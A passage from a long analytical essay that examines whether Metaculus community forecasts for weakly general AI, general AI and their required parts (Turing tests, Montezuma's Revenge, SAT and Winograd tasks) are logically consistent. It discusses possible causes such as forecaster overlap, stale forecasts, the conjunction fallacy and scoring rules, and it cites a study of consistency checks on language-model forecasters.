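| 30 October 2025 | Long Turing test | 9 Nov 2026 | 10 May 2029 | Oct 2033 | 175 |
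| 20 June 2026 | Weakly general AI | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | about 1,700 |
| Later in 2026 | Weakly general AI | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | about 1,800 |

In late October 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question gave weakly general AI a 50% chance by 17 October 2027. On the same day, the forecast on Barnett's page gave the long Turing test about a 34% chance by that date (own arithmetic). If weakly general AI required passing the long Turing test, these forecasts would violate the ordering rule by 16 percentage points.

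The winter before, the order was also reversed at all three points. By the date when forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance, they gave the long Turing test less than 25%. By the dates when they gave weakly general AI 50% and 75%, they gave the long Turing test 30% and 54% (own arithmetic). A forecast curve that was only too wide or too narrow would have reversed the order at just one end.

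The forecasts are compatible if the silver test is enough easier than the long one. Weakly general AI can't be more likely than its Loebner part, so in October 2025 a consistent forecaster who accepted a 50% chance of weakly general AI by 17 October 2027 had to give the silver test at least 50% by that date. The median for the silver test therefore had to be at least 19 months earlier than the median for the long test. That minimum assumes that the other three parts, and the requirement that a single system meet all four, would cause no delay. If a system that passed the silver test had only an 80% chance of meeting the other conditions by then, the forecaster had to give the silver test about 63% (own arithmetic).

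Metaculus users thought the silver test was much easier than the long Turing test. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new forecasts by 24 December 2024, with a community prediction of 60% from 791 forecasters. "By 2026" could mean by the start or the end of the year. That winter, forecasters gave the long Turing test less than a 25% chance of being passed by the start of 2026 and about 31% by the end. They gave weakly general AI about 31% by the start and 51% by the end (own arithmetic). On either reading, they considered the silver test most likely, followed by weakly general AI and then the long Turing test, which is consistent.

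This is the most direct check available on the Loebner part, and the forecasts pass it, though the 60% may be some months older than the others. They also allow for a system passing the silver test but failing another part. If a system had passed the silver test, the chance that weakly general AI had arrived would be about 84% if the title means the end of 2026, and 52% if it means the start (own arithmetic).

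The silver test may not be that much easier than the long test. Its pass mark is at least as strict, because half the judges must prefer the program to the one person it competes with. In a long test with five human participants, half the judges have to prefer the AI to only one of them. The Loebner finals also had expert judges, according to the LessWrong post.

The difference would have to come mainly from the shorter conversations, the looser rules of evidence, and the human participants, who may not know how to show what a language model can't do. Together, these advantages could plausibly account for 16 points. They would have to account for more if Montezuma's Revenge or the one-system rule causes much delay.

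The 2026 forecasts show that the weakly general AI date can move quickly in both directions. On 20 June, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, eight months later than the October median. By the time the question had 682 comments, up from 617, the median had moved almost ten months earlier.

To restore the order, the long Turing test median of May 2029 would have had to move more than ten months earlier in June, and 20 months earlier against the later forecast. If the median had not moved since October 2025, the long test would have had a 41% chance of being passed by the June median date and a 33% chance by the later one (own arithmetic). The silver test's chance would then need to be higher than the long test's by 9 percentage points in June and by 17 against the later forecast, compared with 16 in October.

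### From the silver test to AGI

Another Metaculus question asks how much time will pass between the silver test and AGI. In mid-October 2025, the median forecast was 1.33 years, with quartiles of 1.07 and 2.84 years. A month later, Metaculus still listed 41 forecasters, but the upper quartile had fallen to 2.53 years.

The title of Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) doesn't define AGI. The question opened on 7 May 2020, three months before the listed opening date of the general AI question (5121), so it can't have been based on that question. Question 3479 already existed, and its title then called the event the first "Artificial General Intelligence" system. The 2020 question therefore more likely refers to 3479 than to 5121, unless it used a separate definition or its definition was changed later.

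If AGI here means question 3479, the forecast is for the time between passing the silver test and reaching AGI. That time would be zero if the silver test were the last part to be passed and the system that passed it already met the other requirements. A median of 1.3 years means that forecasters expected something else to delay AGI, which contradicts the LessWrong author's view that the silver test is the hardest part. But the lower quartile is so close to one year that the question's range may start there. In that case, forecasters who expected AGI within weeks of the silver test couldn't have entered that forecast accurately.

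If AGI is defined as in the general AI question, the forecast looks far too short. A system should pass the silver test before weakly general AI arrives, or at the same time, and in October 2025 the median dates for weakly general AI and general AI were about 5.7 years apart. However, the difference between the medians can be much longer than the median wait.

A safer check uses the probabilities directly. Weakly general AI had a 50% chance by 17 October 2027, so the silver test had at least that. The wait had a 75% chance of being no more than 2.84 years. Even if these two outcomes overlap as little as possible, general AI must have at least a 25% chance by August 2030. Its forecast chance was about 35% (own arithmetic), so a person could have held all three views consistently. That person would have to think that a long delay is likely in only a minority of futures, and that the silver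 test itself comes late in many of those futures.

A larger question shows the same pattern. Also in late October 2025, 332 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months (2.7 years) after "(weak) AGI". That is less than half the difference between the medians for weakly general AI and general AI. Many forecasters may therefore have expected superintelligence before any system qualified under question 5121, perhaps because an AI could be superintelligent without having built a model Ferrari, as that question requires. The difference between the two general AI medians fell to 4.6 years in June 2026 and 3.2 years in the later forecast (own arithmetic), while the superintelligence estimate fell only to 28.1 months.

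The 1.3-year figure deserves little weight in any of these comparisons. Under Metaculus's default rule, a forecast on that question expires after about a year (own arithmetic), so far fewer than 41 may still count.

### Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus appears to have no standalone date question on the Winograd or SAT requirement. Both requirements looked close to being met in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 on SAT mathematics, well above the required 600 or so, and 87.5% on Winogrande, just below the required 90%. But the question also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data, and a model trained on a large share of the public internet very probably exceeds that limit. A developer might have to train a model specially to stay within it, even though newer models are far better at mathematics than the exam requires.

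Several questions are about Montezuma's Revenge alone, but the most direct one is too old to use. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) stopped taking forecasts in August 2018, with a median of June 2019 from 90 forecasters. Question 3479 opened 17 months after that one closed, so the two were never open at the same time.

Metaculus' later question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a harder task than question 3479, allowing less than 30 minutes to learn the game instead of 100 hours. In August 2025, its 61 forecasters had a median of 28 February 2026, with quartiles of 27 March 2025 and 27 June 2027. All three dates are earlier than the corresponding dates on Anthony's question at the end of that month, so the forecasts pass. Passing with this harder task is a stronger result than passing with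 the 100-hour requirement would be.

However, about 37% of the game forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed. Removing that share moves its median to February 2027, still two months before the median for weakly general AI, but moves its lower quartile to April 2026, three months after the lower quartile for weakly general AI (own arithmetic). The two forecasts remain consistent, since a system could need 50 hours to learn the game and qualify as weakly general AI anyway, but the comfortable margin between them came largely from old forecasts.

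Forecasters have also overestimated progress on this game before. In early 2021, 35 people predicted the highest score that a system without built-in knowledge of the game would have reached by February 2023. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) shows a median of 1.08 million and a lower quartile of 137,000. The result was 43,791, at the bottom of the range forecasters could choose from, so the record had probably not improved in two years. The score doesn't show how many of the 24 rooms a program explored or how long it trained. But it suggests that researchers had lost interest in the game, and a part that nobody works on can delay the whole even if it is technically within reach.

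No developer appears to have shown one system that meets all three requirements. A language model can do the Winograd and SAT questions, and a specialised program can learn Montezuma's Revenge, but combining the two under one name would break the one-system rule. One trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it for these reasons, citing the game and the "unified system" requirement. The market was at 29% at the time, although its rules required only agreement among industry experts and didn't mention the game.

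## Why a whole can be forecast earlier than one of its parts

In October 2025, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI to arrive a year and a half before an AI would pass the long Turing test. That order makes sense if the Loebner part of question 3479 is much easier than two hours with expert judges. But it could also come from the way Metaculus collects forecasts, or from a mistake in reasoning about combinations of events. The displayed dates look the same in each case, so we need other evidence to find the cause.

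### Questions that don't match

If a mismatch in wording causes the reversal, it should disappear when the proxy is replaced by a question that matches the requirement more closely. Only the long Turing test has such a replacement, the silver test, and the reversal does disappear with it. General AI is also forecast earlier than the household robot, but this needs no special explanation because general AI doesn't require such a robot.

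Forecasters can also disagree about what the same wording means. Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract and warns that forecasts will be poor if careful readers interpret them differently. Someone who counts a large LEGO set as "the equivalent of" the model Ferrari should forecast general AI earlier than someone who expects glue and decals. Forecasters would have to say how they read the criteria to reveal this kind of mismatch, because comparing the wording of two questions can't.

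### Different forecasters

In February 2025, Metaculus had 1,499 forecasters on general AI, 171 on the long Turing test and 138 on competition coding. Even if all 171 were also among the general AI forecasters, at least 1,328 of those forecasters had not forecast this version of the Turing test. Metaculus also gives newer forecasts more weight. If every forecast still counted, the newest 52 or so carried half the weight on general AI, and the newest 16 or so carried half the weight on the long Turing test (own arithmetic). These two groups of forecasters might not have overlapped at all.

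If different people answered the two questions, each person could be consistent while the community predictions were not. Combined forecasts are guaranteed to stay in the correct order only if both include the same people with the same weights. Recalculating both predictions using only people who answered both questions would test this. If the part was then forecast no later than the whole, the difference between the crowds was the cause. The totals that Metaculus displays aren't enough to do this recalculation.

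Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of forecasters matters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy, compared scores on two sets of AI questions. On 11 questions from 2019 and 2020 with numbers or dates as answers, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had an average log score of 1.766, where higher is better. The average in a later tournament with prize money was 0.701. But the questions also differed, and the first set had only 11.

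Forecasts made by different groups of people can still be in the right order. The February forecasts for the long Turing test and competition coding were both earlier than the one for general AI, although few of the people who forecast general AI can have forecast either of these parts.

### Forecasts that nobody renews

When forecasters neglect a question, its forecast may still give probability to dates that have passed, and its median may hardly move while the median for general AI jumps. In 2025, the MMLU and Montezuma's Revenge forecasts still gave probability to past dates, and the long Turing test median hardly moved while the general AI median jumped.

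The general AI median moved to a later date that year, so the neglect made the order look safer. Good news for AI would have the opposite effect, and the general AI forecast is volatile enough for this to matter. A commenter under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gave an 80% chance that the median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. If the long Turing test forecast had stayed where it was, moving the general AI median five years earlier would have reversed the order in either of the 2025 pairs (own arithmetic).

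Out-of-date forecasts can also hide a reversal, because they still put probability on dates that have passed, which makes a part's forecast too early. This happened at the lower quartile for Montezuma's Revenge.

The best evidence would be a series of dated forecasts for both questions around a major AI announcement. If a reversal appeared within days and faded as people returned to the smaller question, it would be hard to explain any other way. The surviving copies of the forecasts are too far apart in time to show whether this happened.

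### Forecasts of the title

Some forecasters may answer a question's title and pay little attention to its requirements. Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this when the median forecasts were 2027 for weakly general AI and 2032 for general AI. One thought these dates were far too early for the criteria as written. The other thought the questions were badly designed and that nobody could tell whether people were forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI.

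The main example was the Turing test, in which a judge could ask how to make chemical weapons and any mainstream chatbot would reveal itself by stiffly explaining why it couldn't help. The second user pointed out that this might still be true after AGI arrived, since someone would also have to build a system that could pass. The first user gave the limit on SAT exams in the training data as another example.

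The chatbot's lecture is the weaker objection, because it reflects how companies train their products. A developer who wanted to pass the test could train a version that turned down the request the way a person would. The SAT limit is the stronger objection, because developers have little reason to respect it unless they are trying to resolve this question. Yet in August 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 75% chance of arriving by June 2030. That forecast implies at least a 75% chance that one system will meet the SAT condition and also learn an old video game within 100 hours. Some forecasters had probably not thought about those requirements, and others may have expected a lenient ruling.

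The second user also pointed out that all the tasks are short, so a system could complete them and still be unable to replace most office workers, whose projects last for weeks. Someone could therefore expect question 5121 to resolve in 2032 and AGI to arrive in the 2040s without contradiction, so an early date doesn't prove that a forecaster ignored the criteria.

Forecasters who read only the question titles can predict general AI earlier than one of its required parts because some titles give more detail than others. "First general AI system" leaves readers to imagine the machine, while the title about competition-level coding problems includes the 80% threshold. An experiment could measure this effect by showing some forecasters only the title and others the full criteria. No one appears to have done this for the two general AI questions.

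Metaculus's edits are a poor substitute for an experiment. Removing the 75% minimum from the exam part made the question's definition of general AI easier to meet, but the median forecast date was later in October 2025 than in February. The date of the edit is unknown. Few forecasters can have thought the exam would be the last requirement to be met, so even careful readers might have had no reason to change their forecasts.

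### Overrating combinations

People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the standard demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.

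The description fits a feminist and doesn't fit a bank teller, so the added detail makes the answer sound more like Linda. When the researchers left out the description, almost everyone got the order right. Training in statistics made the error less common, but of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made it when they rated both statements.

A second set of studies is closer to what happens on Metaculus. Each person estimated either the chance of an event alone or the chance of the same event with a possible cause. The participants were 245 students and 115 attendees of a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts.

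| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Forecasters | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Congress participants | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Congress participants | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

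The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very large estimates from dominating the average. The invasion made the diplomatic break easier to imagine, and the forecasters more than tripled its probability despite their professional experience.

The same thing could happen with general AI. A forecaster who imagines one brilliant machine may easily imagine it passing every test, but may struggle to imagine why anyone would have a robot glue together a model car. The idea of general intelligence would then provide the common cause, as the invasion did in the diplomatic example.

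The effect on dates may be smaller, for two reasons. First, the events in the table were rare and had to happen within a year, whereas the general AI comparisons involve probabilities near 25%, 50% and 75%, and a probability of 50% can't triple. Second, the parts of question 5121 have no obvious causal connection to one another, and the error seems to be less common when the parts are unrelated. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, the error rate fell to 29%.

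The two psychologists also designed their problems to produce the error, and they say the results don't show how common it is in general. They mention earlier studies of a milder mistake that may be more relevant, in which people often overestimate the probability of a combination but don't rate it as more likely than its parts. On Metaculus, this mistake would put the forecast date for general AI too close to the date for its last part, but still after it. The February 2025 forecasts might be an example, because they left fairly little room for the other parts to delay general AI once an AI had passed the long Turing test. But forecasters could also have had good reasons to expect the parts to arrive together.

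Asking about the parts first might reduce the error. In a version of the heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error. This fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 11% when they also worked with counts out of 100 men instead of percentages. Metaculus lists the four parts of each general AI question but doesn't ask for a forecast on each before accepting one for the whole. If it randomly assigned some forecasters to forecast the parts first, and they gave later dates for the whole than other forecasters did, that would be good evidence that the fallacy affects these questions.

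### Why an inconsistency can last

Metaculus has no traders to correct a violation of the ordering rule. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* says that the site is not a prediction market, unlike Kalshi, where people bet money on events. On a betting market, traders who profited from a violation would push the two prices back into order. A mismatch between Metaculus's AI questions therefore cannot be a trading opportunity that too few traders had exploited, as a LessWrong user once suggested it might be.

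Someone who spots an inconsistency between two Metaculus questions can only enter a forecast on each and perhaps leave a comment. One forecast out of hundreds hardly moves the median. In a prediction market, one person with enough money could correct both prices.

Metaculus scores each question separately, but forecasters can still improve their total score by fixing their own inconsistencies. Suppose two yes-or-no questions have the same deadline, and someone gives the whole a 50% chance and a required part 30%. Changing both forecasts to 40% improves the total score whatever happens. In Metaculus's Baseline points, which compare a forecast with chance, the gain is about 9 if both events happen, 68 if only the part does, and 4 if neither does (own arithmetic).

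On the general AI question (5121), however, the reward is very small. Metaculus averages scores from the opening date to the scheduled closing date, which is in 2199 for this question, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is 183, so a year of perfect forecasts would add about one point to the final average. If general AI arrived in June 2033, someone who had forecast perfectly since the opening day would earn about 13 points (own arithmetic). A perfect forecast on a one-year question that ran to its closing date could earn all 183.

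An error that everyone makes doesn't lower anyone's Peer score, because the score compares forecasters with one another. Metaculus acknowledges that people could get decent scores by copying the community prediction, so it hides that prediction at first on many tournament questions. Copying two inconsistent community predictions would renew both forecasts and give the inconsistency extra weight.

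Metaculus has two features that make related forecasts easier to compare. A question group puts several questions on one page, so forecasters can see when their answers conflict. But Metaculus scores each question independently and doesn't require the community predictions to be consistent. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. They could directly estimate how likely general AI is once an AI has passed the Turing test, but both events need an existing yes-or-no question, and the main AI questions are about dates.

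### The shortage of volunteer effort

The commenter who predicted the large swings in the general AI median thought inconsistencies were everywhere on Metaculus and that its users knew it. In one example, the forecast gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed. In another, forecasters had put 14% on an outcome that the question's rules excluded. The commenter believed users could easily fix most of these problems but were nearly all unpaid and short of time.

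According to the comment, only 601 people had more than 1,000 points at the time, and one person had reached exactly 1,000 by forecasting on just six questions. The site had thousands of questions, each with a long text to read and a forecast to keep up to date, and its most active users tended to burn out. Questions with prize money or a connection to the news got more attention, but not enough to remove every inconsistency.

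This account fits both the slow changes on the smaller AI questions and the scoring rules, under which forecasters earn almost nothing for years of work on the general AI question. But the commenter gave no links or dates for the examples, so nobody can check how typical they were.

The commenter also claimed that an AI question with a "stronger operationalization" could have an earlier median than one with a weaker version, which is easier to test. The phrase comes from the old title of question 5121, so the comparison was probably with question 3479. The later forecasts don't show this pattern. In each of four periods between the winter of 2024 and the second half of 2026, the general AI median was 3.2 to 5.7 years later than the weakly general AI median. Forecasters also expected the long Turing test to be passed after weakly general AI, and gave it a lower chance of being passed before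 2030 than the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

Many forecasters seemed to expect superintelligence before general AI, although superintelligence sounds more demanding. This is the closest case to what the commenter described. The model-car requirement for general AI could explain that order.

None of this disproves the claim about 2022, because we don't have a forecast for each question from the same week of that year. The general AI median changed so much that year that the order of the two forecasts could have briefly reversed. Even if it did, the forecasts would have been odd but not contradictory, since question 5121 doesn't require everything that question 3479 does.

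### Whether inconsistent forecasts are less accurate

If a site gives a whole a 50% chance and a part it requires 30%, at least one figure must be wrong, and the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points. But we can't tell from this which forecast to change, and a consistent pair could be much further from the truth.

The long Turing test forecast comes from fewer people, but that is not strong evidence that it is the forecast that should change. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from the AI tournament and found no correlation between accuracy and the number of forecasters or forecasts. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, a range in which extra people may add little accuracy. These results suggest that having 171 forecasters instead of 1,499 would not by itself make the long Turing test forecast less accurate.

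Prieto measured accuracy when each question closed, and most of the questions resolved within about two years, so the result may not apply to forecasts about the 2030s that people rarely update. An analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions found that accuracy did improve with more forecasters. Prieto suspected that time explained part of this, because older questions have both more forecasters and more information.

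The tournament also suggests that attention and prize money don't guarantee accuracy. Its average log score was 0.701, well below the 2.17 for all resolved number and date questions on the site. The questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have taken less care. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Muehlbacher, who works for Metaculus, asked whether these differences between categories were due to a lasting bias or to chance.

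No study appears to have measured whether Metaculus's inconsistent AI forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones. The nearest evidence comes from AI forecasters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested systems based on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. For each set, they created groups of logically related questions and measured how much the systems' answers conflicted.

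Their main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent answers. They compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means the less consistent systems were also less accurate.

| Consistency check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
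|---|---|---|
| An event is no more likely than something it requires | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of two events together fits their separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chance of two events together fits the chance of one if the other happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The ordering rule, the first check, has the weakest correlation with accuracy in the table. The conditional check is much more informative, perhaps because it requires the forecasts to match exactly, while the ordering rule accepts a wide range of answers. For general AI, this suggests that the implied chance of achieving the other parts once an AI passes the Turing test may be more informative than the order of the dates.

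Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on college-level MMLU questions correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, which is similar to or higher than the correlations for the ordering rule. The correlations also compare different forecasters, so they don't show that a single crowd, such as Metaculus's, is less accurate on the questions where its forecasts conflict. The questions resolved within a few months, so the results may not apply to forecasts about the next decade.

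The researchers also tried to improve the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, by adjusting them until related answers agreed better. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A system that answers 50% to every question can pass several of the checks, even though its answers contain no information about the future. Moving the general AI date to fit the dates of its parts could likewise remove an inconsistency without improving the forecast.
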